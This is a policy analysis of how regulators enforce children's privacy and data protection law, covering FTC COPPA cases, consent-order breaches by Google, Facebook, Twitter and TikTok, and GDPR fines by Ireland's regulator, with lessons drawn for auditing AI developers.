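The Justice Department announced a larger settlement with TikTok in August 2026, for $400 million, but a judge has refused to accept all of its terms.

In the ten cases from 2017 to 2022 that alleged a breach of the rule, companies had to pay about $180 million, and YouTube's share was 94%. The companies in the other nine cases had to pay just over $10 million in total. The total for all ten is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary offender can expect to pay.

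The FTC's complaint against Epic Games also went beyond data collection. Fortnite's default settings let adults talk to children by live voice chat, and the FTC alleged that Epic hid the switch to turn this off in the middle of a long settings page. As Bedoya noted, the complaint described players who bullied, threatened and sexually harassed children. The FTC used a privacy case to change a risky product design. It might do the same with a chatbot made for children, where missing parental consent would be easier to prove than a dangerous conversation style.

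COPPA enforcement has also continued through changes of government. The FTC announced the Cognosphere settlement in the last days of the Biden administration, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Law Recap 2025*, and the Disney and Apitor settlements under President Trump. The law firm Reed Smith saw the latter two as proof that the new chairman meant his promise to make children's privacy a priority, while Loeb & Loeb called the agency's recent cases "somewhat routine". The FTC has brought cases at about the same rate since 2018, which supports Loeb & Loeb's view.

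### Penalties that companies could not pay

The law requires the FTC to consider a company's ability to pay and to stay in business when it sets a penalty. The agency often announces a large penalty against a small company and then suspends most of it.

| Company | Announced penalty | Amount due |
|---|---|---|
| Explore Talent (2018) | $500,000 | $235,000 |
| HyperBeard (2020) | $4 million | $150,000 |
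| Recolor (2021) | $3 million | $100,000 |
| OpenX (2021) | $7.5 million | $2 million |
| Apitor (2025) | $500,000 | $0 |
| Total | $15.5 million | about $2.5 million |

These five companies had to pay only 16% of the announced total. A company that lies about its finances can lose this reduction. HyperBeard, for example, would owe the full $4 million if it or its chief executive had misrepresented their finances. Alston & Bird (2025) pointed out that Apitor's order also did not require an independent assessor to check the company's compliance, although many earlier FTC settlements had.

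Suspended penalties should matter less for frontier AI developers, most of which can easily pay a few million dollars. But many companies that sell companion chatbots or AI toys are small, and the FTC may be unable to collect much from them.

Officials have also disagreed about how large the penalties should be. Noah Phillips, then a commissioner, dissented in the HyperBeard case and argued that many breaches of privacy laws, including COPPA, do little harm in the traditional sense. Bedoya replied that the unauthorised collection of children's data had exposed them to predators, hackers and manipulative marketing. Berg's *COPPA as Catalyst* proposed a more predictable method borrowed from the Environmental Protection Agency, which bases a penalty on the offender's gain and the seriousness of the offence. This seems a better basis for AI safety penalties than harm alone, because a developer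 that skips a safety test saves money even if nothing goes wrong.

### How many children's apps broke the rule?

A low number of cases could mean that most companies obey the law. Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, a study of 5,855 popular free Android apps for children. They ran each app on a modified version of Android that recorded what personal data the app sent and to whom. A program tapped the screen at random in place of a user. Random taps can't give a parent's verified consent, so any app that sent data requiring that consent did so without it.

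About 57% of the apps, or more than 3,300, appeared to violate COPPA. The usual cause was third-party code that developers had added to show advertising or measure how people used the app. Many suppliers of this code offered a setting for children's apps, but most developers had not used it or had set it up incorrectly. In 19% of the apps, the code collected personal data even though its supplier's terms banned its use in children's products.

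The study found potential violations, which is a weaker finding than a court's. It also covered only free Android apps, and it predates the YouTube settlement, so the rate today may be lower. But even if half of the flagged apps were legal, more than 1,600 apps in a single app store would have been breaking the law.

At two cases a year, the chance of a case over any given app would have been about 1 in 1,650 a year, even if every case had concerned one of those 3,300 apps. Multiplying that by the average penalty of $360,000 from the first two decades gives an expected cost of about $220 a year. This leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the burden of a 20-year order, and a famous company is much more likely to face a case than an obscure one. Still, the fear of a penalty alone probably didn't make many small developers comply with the law.

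Some conduct had improved before then. The FTC's 2007 review found that many of the most popular children's websites had stopped asking for personal information or asked only for an email address. Website operators told the agency that they had found ways to offer games and newsletters without that information. They gave no data to support this, but anyone could check it by visiting their websites. Parents couldn't see the apps' data collection, however, and researchers needed special software to detect it. A rule may therefore change visible conduct more than hidden conduct, which is a poor sign for promises about the security of model weights.

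Apitor's robot toy worked through an app that contained code from a Chinese company, and the FTC alleged that this code collected children's locations without their parents' consent. A company that builds a children's chatbot on another developer's model could similarly be held responsible for a component that it did not make and may not fully understand.

### Self-regulatory programmes

Industry bodies need the FTC's approval to run compliance programmes like the one that removed Miniclip. These programmes are known legally as "safe harbors" and are unrelated to the Safe Harbor programme for European data. A company that joins one is usually subject to its reviews and discipline instead of a formal FTC investigation. The FTC had approved seven programmes by 2018. In 2007 it called the approach cost-effective, which is understandable given its small staff.

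Supervision of the programmes has been weak at times. In 2021 one programme withdrew after FTC staff said they planned to recommend revoking its approval. TRUSTe, which ran another, settled FTC charges in 2014 that it had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out the yearly checks it had promised of websites carrying its privacy seals.

Part of the difficulty is that companies choose a programme and pay it, so a strict programme risks losing members to a lenient one. The auditors under the White House accord will have a similar conflict of interest, because each developer hires its own. COPPA at least lets the FTC approve a programme and withdraw that approval, and the threat of withdrawal seems to have worked in 2021. The accord gives no authority an equivalent power over the auditors.

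### What changed on YouTube

The order against YouTube required it to build a system that let channel owners mark their videos as made for children. From January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalised ads on the marked videos. This is one of the few COPPA cases in which researchers have measured the aftermath.

*COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson, Lin and colleagues, 2023) followed 5,066 of the top American channels and compared those that made children's videos with the rest. After the change, the children's channels produced 13% less content than they otherwise would have, and some switched to making videos for older audiences. Their views fell by 22%. YouTube could no longer match videos to viewers as well, so the remaining audience was more concentrated on the biggest channels.

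The order clearly changed how YouTube worked, so it passed the last of the five steps from a breach to a change in conduct. Independent video makers, who had not been part of the case, lost income, while YouTube kept its wider business. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic began two months later and may have affected children's viewing differently from adults'. The study also does not measure whether children's privacy improved. If children moved to videos that were not marked as made for children, advertisers could have kept tracking them there.

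In mid-2020, YouTube told Disney that it had relabelled more than 300 of the company's videos as made for children. The FTC's complaint, as summarised by the law firm Willkie (2025), alleged that Disney still did not change its policy for uploading videos. The penalty came five years later. Disney also had to set up a ten-year programme to review whether each video it uploads is for children. It can end the programme early if YouTube introduces, and Disney uses, technology that reliably establishes viewers' ages.

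### The most and least enforced duties

The FTC has enforced the duties to notify parents and get their consent far more than any others. Almost every case has involved them, from the first three in 2001 to Disney and Apitor in 2025. An investigator can often prove a breach by creating an account with a child's date of birth and seeing whether the service asks for a parent. It is usually harder to establish that the law applied at all, because the company may deny that its service was for children or that it knew their ages.

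The FTC has rarely enforced the rule against demanding unnecessary information. It did so against the popcorn company and the maker of Etch A Sketch in 2002, but has seldom made it the main charge since. Parents' right to delete their children's data also played little part in enforcement until the Alexa case, in which the FTC alleged that Amazon had not fully honoured deletion requests. The limit on keeping data dates from 2013, but the FTC made little use of it until 2022, when it began citing the limit in cases against larger companies.

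The duty to keep data reasonably secure is the closest match to an AI developer's duty to have adequate safeguards, since both depend on expert judgement. Of the ten cases from 2017 to 2022 that alleged a breach of the rule, three concerned poor security, at the toy maker VTech, the dress-up website i-Dressup and Retina-X, which sold phone-monitoring apps. Hackers had broken into all three companies before the FTC brought its cases. VTech's hacker could reach children's photographs and home addresses, and the company paid $650,000 a little over two years after the hack. Other children's services presumably had equally poor security but were not hacked, and the FTC did not bring cases against them. If AI enforcement follows this pattern, authorities will seldom challenge a developer's safeguards until those safeguards have visibly failed.

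## What happens when a company breaks an order it has already accepted?

The main threat behind a consent order is the civil penalty for breaking it. Google, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok each accepted a privacy order, and the FTC later accused each of breaking it. All four agreed to settle before any court ruled on whether they had.

| Company | First order final | Second settlement | Time between | Amount | Share of a year's revenue | Who exposed the breach |
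|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | August 2012 | 10 months | $22.5 million | 0.06% | A Stanford researcher |
| Facebook | August 2012 | July 2019 | 7 years | $5 billion | 9% | Journalists and a whistleblower |
| Twitter | March 2011 | May 2022 | 11 years | $150 million | 3% | Twitter |
| TikTok | March 2019 | August 2026 | 7 years | $400 million | 0.3% | FTC staff |

The shares are based on worldwide revenue in the year before the settlement, except for TikTok's. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, does not publish full accounts, so TikTok's share is based on press reports that put ByteDance's 2024 revenue at about $155 billion. TikTok owes $100 million of its $400 million only if a court ends the 2019 order, and a judge has refused to end it.

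Google's penalty equaled about five hours of its revenue, and Facebook's equaled about a month of its revenue. Only Facebook's was large enough to worry a frontier AI developer, and it followed a worldwide political scandal.

### How the four breaches came to light

Google's order concerned Buzz, a social network it launched in 2010. The FTC alleged that Google had used deceptive tactics and broken its privacy promises. The order barred the company from misrepresenting how much control people had over the collection of their information, and it was the FTC's first to require a comprehensive privacy programme.

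Google also told users of Apple's Safari browser that they did not need to opt out of its advertising cookies, small files that let a company follow someone from site to site, because Safari blocked them by default. According to the FTC, Google then bypassed the block by exploiting an exception in Safari's settings to place a temporary cookie, which allowed the advertising cookies through.

Stanford researcher Jonathan Mayer described the practice in *Safari Trackers* (2012). He found the code in ads on 22 of the 100 most popular websites, and Google disabled it after the Wall Street Journal called, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The FTC announced the penalty six months later.

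Mayer concluded that Google had intentionally circumvented the setting. EFF, a digital rights group, thought the tracking was probably an unintended side effect of a feature that showed people their friends' recommendations. The FTC did not have to decide whether Google acted intentionally, because a false statement could violate the order either way. An AI developer under a similar order could be liable for a false claim about its model even if the developer believed the claim was true.

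The FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, warned that companies that broke orders would end up "paying many times what it would have cost to comply". That may have been true for Google, which could have corrected a few sentences on a help page instead. One commissioner voted against the settlement because it let Google deny liability.

Facebook's order barred it from misleading users about their privacy settings and required it to get their consent before sharing their information more widely than those settings allowed. In its 2019 complaint, the FTC alleged that Facebook had let app developers collect data about the friends of people who used their apps, even when those friends had restricted who could see it. Facebook had warned users about this on its privacy settings page, but removed the warning roughly four months after the order became final.

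The best-known example involved a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Its developer, the academic Aleksandr Kogan, passed data on as many as 87 million Facebook users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The Guardian reported on the data collection in December 2015, but the FTC did not announce an investigation until March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee had told newspapers how large the collection was.

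Twitter accepted its order after hackers twice took administrative control of its service in 2009. From 2013 to 2019, it broke the order by asking users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts and then using this information to target advertising. Twitter disclosed this itself in October 2019 and called it a mistake. The order required an outside assessment every two years throughout that period.

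TikTok's order came from a COPPA case in which Musical.ly, an app that ByteDance had bought and merged into TikTok, paid a $5.7 million penalty. The FTC alleged that TikTok began violating the order soon after it took effect. Children could avoid the age question by signing in through Google or Instagram, and TikTok's reviewers spent an average of five to seven seconds deciding whether an account belonged to a child. One compliance employee wrote, "We can get in trouble … because of COPPA."

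This investigation began with the agency's own review of whether Musical.ly was complying with the order, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Bytedance/Musical.ly* (2024). The order therefore helped the FTC notice the problem, but the government did not sue until August 2024. The law allowed up to $51,744 per violation per day. At that rate, $400 million is the maximum penalty for about 7,700 violations lasting one day each, and the case concerned millions of children.

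### What an outside assessor examines

An FTC privacy order often requires the company to hire an independent assessor every two years. The company chooses and pays the assessor. Under Facebook's 2012 order, an FTC official had to approve the choice, and the assessor needed at least three years' experience in privacy and data protection.

The first assessment covered six months and each later one covered two years, for the 20-year life of the order. The assessor had to:

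1. list the privacy controls that Facebook had put in place;
2. explain why they suited the company's size and the sensitivity of its data;
3. explain how they met the requirements of the order; and
4. certify that they had worked well enough throughout the period to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy.

Facebook had to send the first report to the FTC, but later ones only if the agency asked. Google's order also required an initial assessment and then one every two years for 20 years, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Google Settles FTC Deceptive Privacy Practice Charges Regarding Google Buzz*.

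Facebook's managers had a larger role in these reports than their common name, "audits", often suggests. The managers first asserted in writing that the company had an effective privacy programme, measured against criteria specific to Facebook. The accounting firm PwC then gave an opinion on that assertion. PwC ran tests, mainly to check whether the controls Facebook had described were operating, so it could easily miss a serious risk that Facebook had left out of its description.

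Megan Gray, who had worked on the Safari case at the FTC, criticised this arrangement in a 2018 paper for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. She argued that the reports relied too heavily on management's own statements and that the public should not mistake them for true audits.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

Kogan's app collected most of its data in 2014, during the assessment period that ran from February 2013 to February 2015. Facebook learned from the press in December 2015, during the next assessment period, that he had passed the data on. PwC approved Facebook's controls for both periods, concluding in its 2017 report that they had operated with "sufficient effectiveness" throughout the second.

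The public knows about that report because EPIC, the advocacy group behind the Passport complaint, obtained a copy through a freedom of information request. The published version is heavily redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook told PwC about Kogan. Either PwC lacked the most important fact of the period, or it knew and apparently did not consider the episode serious enough to change its conclusion.

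The FTC's 2019 complaint helps explain how a control could pass an assessment and still fail. Facebook did not screen developers before giving them access to data. It relied instead on enforcing its rules after a violation, and the FTC alleged that it considered a developer's financial value to the company when deciding how severely to respond. An assessor who checked whether Facebook had rules and an enforcement team would have found both. To find the weakness, the assessor would have needed to sample violations and compare how Facebook treated valuable developers with how it treated the rest.

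In Google's first assessment, PwC again found the privacy controls effective. The assessment covered the six months to April 2012, during which the Safari tracking was discovered. An assessor could reasonably miss one false sentence on a help page at a company that large, but the FTC thought the sentence deserved a record penalty.

### The $5 billion settlement and its critics

The FTC approved the 2019 Facebook settlement by three votes to two. Besides the penalty, the settlement required Facebook to have a privacy committee of independent directors and required Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to certify every quarter that the company was complying. A false certification could expose him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

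It also required the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, rather than rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC still had to approve the assessor, and it gained the power to remove one. The assessor also had to report to the new board committee each quarter. These terms corrected most of the weaknesses in the 2012 order.

Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented because the settlement didn't change Facebook's business model of collecting more data to earn more from advertising, which he blamed for the violations. He also objected that it released Facebook and its executives from liability for violations the FTC had not fully investigated. He doubted that the penalty exceeded what the company had gained. The other dissenter, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, wanted the FTC to sue Facebook and Zuckerberg. She thought the order put too few limits on how the company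 could collect, use and share data.

The majority replied that $5 billion was far more than any privacy regulator had ever obtained, and that a trial would have taken years and might have produced less. They also argued that even if the FTC had won, a judge would not have let it redesign Facebook's management however it wanted.

The majority were probably right about what a court would have awarded, since earlier privacy penalties were much smaller. But the dissenters had the better argument on deterrence. Facebook's share price rose when newspapers reported the figure, which suggests investors had already expected a penalty of about that size. The FTC also never published an estimate of Facebook's gains from the breach to show that it had been unprofitable.

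In May 2023, the FTC tried to tighten the order. It said the new assessor had found several gaps in the privacy programme, and alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had misled parents about whom their children could contact through its Messenger Kids app. The agency proposed to stop Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, and from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that its privacy programme complied.

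Meta argued that the FTC could not rewrite the settlement without the court's consent. A judge rejected that argument in November 2023, and Meta then challenged the constitutionality of the FTC's procedure. Unlike PwC's assessments, the stricter ones had found weaknesses, but the FTC could not impose a remedy without another long legal fight.

### The attempt to end TikTok's order

Neither TikTok nor the government wanted to keep the company's 2019 order when they settled. The Department of Justice announced that TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and another $100 million once a court had cancelled the order (*Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance*, 2026). Gold (2026) reported in *Scoop* that TikTok did not admit wrongdoing, and DW noted that the department had not specified any action against the company beyond the payment.

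The 2019 order required sworn compliance reports for ten years, long-term record-keeping, and the deletion of children's data. It also let the government interview any employee who agreed. PPC Land (2026) lists these terms but no requirement for an outside assessor. If the order had ended, COPPA would still have bound TikTok, but the government would have had to bring a new case over any later breach instead of asking a judge to hold the company in contempt of court.

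The Justice Department asked the court to end outside supervision of TikTok, arguing that the company had new American owners, new managers and better age checks. The request relied largely on management's own claims. The evidence about the age checks came from a sworn statement by a TikTok employee, who said the company banned tens of thousands of suspected under-13 accounts. According to PPC Land, the statement included no estimate of how many children remained on the service or how many of the bans were correct.

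It also argued that enforcement priorities belong to the executive branch and that judges should not second-guess them. If courts accepted this argument, a company under a 20-year order could wait for a friendlier administration and ask to be released.

Judge George Wu wrote that without more details the court could not determine that the settlement was "a durable remedy" (Shepardson 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). At a hearing on 21 September, he said he would not end the order just because the Justice Department had asked, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

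MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported that the judge rejected the whole $400 million deal, whereas Law360 mentioned only the refusal to end the order. Before the hearing, PPC Land had explained that if the order stayed in force, the government would keep the $300 million and TikTok's reporting duties would run until 2029.

The $100 million is a rare indication of what an order costs a company. Constantin (2026), in *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*, calculates that it is about seventeen times the original penalty. TikTok had agreed to pay about $40 million for each of the roughly two and a half years of reports left, although it would also have escaped a permanent injunction. The department may have wanted a larger headline figure. But if the amount reflects what release from the order was worth to TikTok, supervision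 can deter a company more than a modest fine does.

### Apitor's order

Many recent children's privacy orders have required outside assessments. The FTC told Congress in 2022 that its orders against OpenX, VTech, i-Dressup and Retina-X all required them, and that each company had to certify its compliance every year.

Alston & Bird's *Flurry of FTC Activity Shows Enforcement Emphasis on Youth Protection* (2025) describes the requirements of the 2025 order against Apitor, a robot toy maker. The company must send the FTC a compliance report after one year, under penalty of perjury, and report certain changes in its corporate structure within 14 days for the next ten years. It must also create records about complaints and compliance for ten years and keep each one for five.

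The FTC may have thought an assessor too expensive for a company that could not pay its $500,000 penalty. But the alleged breach came from another company's code, so a manager could mistakenly swear in good faith that the toy's app complied. Someone would have to run a technical test to detect what such code sends out.

### What an AI auditor would need

No outside assessment is known to have revealed any of the four breaches, although three of the companies were under orders that required such assessments. Fairly simple tests could have found at least two of the breaches. Mayer used an ordinary computer and an iPhone to catch Google. An assessor could have found one of TikTok's gaps by trying to open an account through Google without giving an age.

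An AI auditor would therefore need access to the models, including versions that only the developer's staff use, and to the documents that describe the safeguards. The auditor should be able to choose which releases to examine and to see the original test results with their dates. If a safety framework promises a test before every release, the auditor can find a breach by comparing test dates with release dates.

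Private interviews with staff would also help. A TikTok compliance employee knew about the risk years before the government sued, and an auditor who spoke only to senior managers might never hear such a warning. Such broad access also creates a security risk, because a careless auditor could leak model weights. The auditor might therefore have to do the most sensitive work on the developer's premises.

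It is harder to keep an assessor independent when the company chooses and pays it, as developers will under the White House accord. Facebook's 2019 order reduced this conflict of interest by letting the FTC remove the assessor. A stronger arrangement would have an authority assign the assessor and bill the developer, so that the assessor could not lose a client by writing a critical report.

The auditor also needs to report to someone who can act. Under the 2012 order, a problem that PwC found early in a reporting period might not have appeared in a report for almost two years, and the FTC would have seen that report only if it had asked for it. An AI developer might release several models in that time. An AI auditor should report a serious breach immediately, both to the authority and to directors who do not run the safety programme, and should publish a version of the report that outsiders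 can check.

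## What have European data protection authorities enforced, and how fast?

The GDPR lets European data protection authorities fine a company for its first breach, which the FTC usually cannot do. They have used this power against most of the largest technology companies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises the many that have their European headquarters in Dublin, and it has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018. Very little of that money has reached the Irish state. In 2025 the DPC collected €125,000, all of it from a Dublin education board, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

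### How a cross-border case moves

A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to one "lead authority", in the country where it has its main European office. This arrangement is known as the one-stop shop. A disputed case goes through six steps:

1. Someone complains to any national authority, which passes the complaint to the lead authority. The lead authority can also open an inquiry on its own initiative.
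2. The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision.
3. It sends the draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object.
4. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.
5. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.
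6. The company can challenge the outcome in court.

Other authorities have used their right to object to make Ireland stricter. Ireland had proposed fining WhatsApp up to €50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million after the other authorities and the Board intervened, according to ITPro's *Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, calculated in *5 years GDPR crisis* (2023) that the Board had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in EU cases, and had overruled only one other country, in a single case. The difference is striking, even though the percentage rests on a small number of decisions and Ireland handles the most contentious companies.

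When the European Data Protection Board told Ireland's Data Protection Commission to open new investigations into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the Commission sued, arguing that the Board had exceeded its powers. It lost in January 2025. The AI Office will not face this kind of resistance from national regulators over general-purpose models, because it supervises their providers itself.

### TikTok's children's case

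In the second half of 2020, TikTok made the accounts of users aged 13 to 17 public by default, so anyone could watch their videos unless those users changed the setting. Ireland's inquiry covered this setting, TikTok's age checks, and "Family Pairing", a feature meant to link a child's account to a parent's.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | The DPC opens an inquiry on its own initiative |
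| 13 September 2022 | It sends a draft decision to the other authorities, and Italy and Berlin later object |
| 2 August 2023 | The Board issues its binding decision |
| 1 September 2023 | The DPC fines TikTok €345 million and gives it three months to comply |
| 10 October 2023 | TikTok asks an EU court to annul the Board's decision |
| 10 February 2026 | The EU's highest court rules, in a WhatsApp case, that companies can bring such challenges |

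The fine came two years after the inquiry began, which was fast by Irish standards. Based on dates from the Data Protection Commission (2023), about half of that time came after the draft decision, while the authorities were arguing with each other.

Berlin wanted to add a finding that TikTok had used "dark patterns", designs that steer people towards a choice, in two pop-ups that pushed children towards public accounts and public videos. The Board agreed. Italy argued that TikTok's age checks were also illegal, although Ireland had found that they complied. The Board had serious doubts about the checks, which children could easily get around, but decided it had too little information to find a breach, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok ordered to eliminate unfair design practices concerning children*.

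The Board could assess the pop-ups by looking at them, but to assess the age checks it had to decide what a company in TikTok's position could reasonably have done in 2020.

The fine can't have caused the most important change, making all under-16s' accounts private, which TikTok said it had done well before the inquiry began (NL Times, *TikTok fined €345 million in data privacy case*, 2023). Regulatory pressure may have contributed, since the Dutch authority had been investigating TikTok before Ireland took over. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the company €750,000 for not giving Dutch children a privacy policy in their own language (Digital Watch, *EDPB resolves dispute on TikTok's children's data processing*). Proving that breach took no expertise.

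The case did not settle the matter. In July 2026 the EU found that TikTok had failed to keep children's accounts private from adults, this time under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms (Euronews, *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults*, 2026).

### Why so little of the money has arrived

An Irish court has to confirm every fine before the DPC can collect it. This is quick if the organization accepts the fine. The DPC fined the education board in June 2025, and a court confirmed the fine that December without opposition.

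Large companies usually appeal. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 for analysing users' behaviour and targeting ads at them without a valid legal basis. LinkedIn appealed within a month. The two sides agreed that the court should first decide four preliminary questions, including what kind of appeal the law allows and whether LinkedIn could introduce new evidence. As of October 2026, two years after the fine, the Supreme Court was due to hear an appeal on these questions, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026), and no court had yet considered whether LinkedIn broke the law.

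Companies can also challenge the Board in the EU's courts. WhatsApp sued over the Board's 2021 decision against it, but a lower court refused to hear the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) reversed that refusal and sent the case back. It took more than four years to establish that WhatsApp was allowed to sue. According to LexisNexis' *EU Court of Justice opens direct actions before General Court* (2026), the ruling could also revive similar stalled appeals by Meta and TikTok.

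TikTok's second large case moved faster. In April 2025 the DPC fined the company €530 million because staff in China could access Europeans' data without adequate protection. It also ordered TikTok to comply within six months or suspend the transfers. TikTok told the High Court that obeying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 the court paused the orders, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers.

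In June 2026 the High Court upheld the fine but told the DPC to reconsider the suspension (Stanciuc, 2026, *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*). TikTok can afford the fine, but the suspension would have forced it to reorganise its business. An authority that orders an AI developer to withdraw a model should expect a similar fight, because the order could cost the developer far more than any fine.

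Companies keep challenging new fines in court. In November 2026, Google challenged a €403 million fine over its use of location data (O'Loughlin, 2026, *Google launches challenge to €403m data protection fine in High Court*). Tinder challenged an €11 million fine about five weeks after receiving it (The Irish Times, 2026, *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*), so even a fairly small fine is apparently worth contesting.

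### How many cases end in a fine?

The best-known figure comes from noyb, an Austrian privacy group that brings many of the largest complaints. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculated that 1.3% of cases before EU authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. It and the other common figures measure different things:

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% of cases ended in a fine | 2018–2023 | Complaints and own-initiative investigations, all EU authorities |
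| 0.26% of cases ended in a fine | 2018–2023 | The same, for Ireland |
| 64% of measures were reprimands | To late 2022 | 159 enforcement measures in EU-level cases |
| 78% of cases settled amicably | 2025 | 163 of the 208 cross-border complaints that Ireland concluded |
| €1.15 billion in fines | 2025 | Fines imposed by all national authorities |
| €530.8 million imposed, €125,000 collected | 2025 | Ireland only |

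The reprimand figure comes from the ICCL, and MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* took that year's total from the Board's annual report. These totals are rough because some authorities keep their fines confidential and courts have reduced or overturned some fines, as the law firm DLA Piper warns in its *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026). A single fine can also make up most of a year's total. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and Data Breach Report 2024* (2024) counted €1.78 billion in fines over about twelve months, two thirds of it from one fine against Meta.

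noyb compared the 378 fines that Spain's data protection authority issued in 2022 with the country's 3.7 million speeding tickets that year. The comparison is a bit unfair, because a speed camera proves the offence by itself and nobody counts the speeding complaints that lead nowhere. But noyb has a point about simple breaches. An authority could deal with ignored requests and unlawful cookie banners in a standard way, and mostly it doesn't.

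The authorities reply that a fine is the wrong outcome for most complaints. In 2025, 42% of the complaints to the DPC were only about access to personal data. Most of these arose from another dispute, often with an employer or over money. Someone who wants a copy of their file gains more from receiving it than from a fine that goes to the treasury. The DPC says an amicable resolution is often the "optimal outcome" in such cases, particularly if the complaint began as a misunderstanding.

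That is persuasive for individual disputes but much less so for a company's standard practices. A company that settles with the one user who complained can go on treating everyone else the same way. In 2023, the ICCL put Ireland's settlement rate at 83% and pointed out that the Board's own guidelines advise against amicable settlements for repeat offences or cases affecting many people (Agence Europe's *GDPR poorly enforced against Big Tech, says Irish association*). Ireland's rate has hardly changed since. None of the six individual cross-border complaints on which the DPC issued a formal decision in 2025 led to a fine. Four ended in reprimands, and in the other two the DPC found no breach.

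Some enforcement without a large fine has clearly worked, though against organisations with fewer resources to resist than TikTok. In 2024 the DPC fined Sligo County Council €29,500 and restricted its use of surveillance cameras. Inspectors visited the following June and found new signs, a digital map of the cameras and better security in the control rooms. In September 2025, after a television programme alleged that a company was selling the precise locations of Irish phones, the DPC identified the company and persuaded it to suspend the use of Irish users' location data.

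noyb also surveyed data protection professionals. About 67% said that a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 62% said the same of a fine against another company. These people may overrate fines, since fines make their advice more valuable. Still, the second figure suggests that an authority with a small budget can influence many companies by punishing one.

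### Which breaches drew the largest fines?

The table groups twelve of the largest GDPR fines by the main breach. It shows the amounts the authorities announced, and several of the fines are under appeal.

| Main breach | Fines | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data outside the EU without adequate protection | Meta €1.2bn (2023), TikTok €530m (2025), Uber €290m (2024) | €2.02bn |
| No valid legal basis for using data | Amazon €746m (2021), Google €403m (2026), Meta €390m (2023), LinkedIn €310m (2024) | €1.85bn |
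| Children's settings | Instagram €405m (2022), TikTok €345m (2023) | €750m |
| Poor safeguards, exposed by a leak | Meta €265m (2022), Meta €251m (2024) | €516m |
| Failing to inform users | WhatsApp €225m (2021) | €225m |

Nearly three quarters of the total value of fines concerns data transfers or the legal basis for using data. In these cases the company seldom disputes what it did, so the authority needs good lawyers but not many engineers. Meta, for example, acknowledged sending Europeans' data to the United States, and the dispute was about whether the law allowed it.

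The GDPR also has vaguer duties that look more like AI safety commitments. One is "data protection by design", which requires a company to build suitable safeguards into its products from the start. This duty was the basis for all of Meta's €265 million fine and €240 million of its €251 million fine, so a duty that depends on expert judgement can support a large penalty. But in both cases outsiders had already taken the data of millions of users, which is also how the American security cases under COPPA began. Regulators don't always need a leak to impose a fine. In 2024 Ireland fined Meta €91 million after the company reported that it had stored some passwords without encryption, though Ireland had no evidence that anyone had abused them.

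Another is the impact assessment, a document in which a company works out the risks of a sensitive project before starting it. This is probably the GDPR's closest equivalent to the risk assessments that AI developers promise in their safety frameworks, but none of the twelve fines rests mainly on it. In 2025 the DPC found that Ireland's Department of Social Protection had left required details out of its assessment of a facial matching system, but this was a minor part of a €550,000 decision. The main finding was that the department had no legal basis for using people's faces.

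In several decisions, authorities increased the fine because of failures in governance and oversight, according to DLA Piper's *Fines and data breach survey 2025* (2025). A poor risk assessment is therefore more likely to increase the fine for another breach than to start a case.

### How long do cases take?

Ireland imposed ten of the twelve fines in the table. The median time from opening the inquiry to the final decision was a little over three years, with a range of 19 months to more than six years. For example, Ireland opened its inquiry into Google's location tracking in February 2020, and Google was only starting its appeal in November 2026. These are the largest cases, so they are weak evidence of how long an ordinary complaint takes.

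Purely Irish cases are slow as well, which suggests that the cross-border procedure is not the only cause of delay. In one such case, the DPC opened an inquiry in October 2019 into a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It finished its investigation reports in March 2021 but did not issue a draft decision until December 2025.

Lack of staff explains only part of this. The DPC had a budget of €29 million and 295 employees at the end of 2025, far more than the 9 to 11 people the FTC had working on COPPA, though the DPC's job is also much wider. Its new cases rose by 45% in 2025, partly because people were using AI to write their complaints. But noyb found that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines.

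The EU adopted a regulation on GDPR procedure in November 2025 to speed up enforcement, and it applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to send a draft decision to the other authorities, or 12 months in a simple case, and can take up to another 12 months if the case is complex. The regulation also sets common rules for accepting complaints and hearing both sides.

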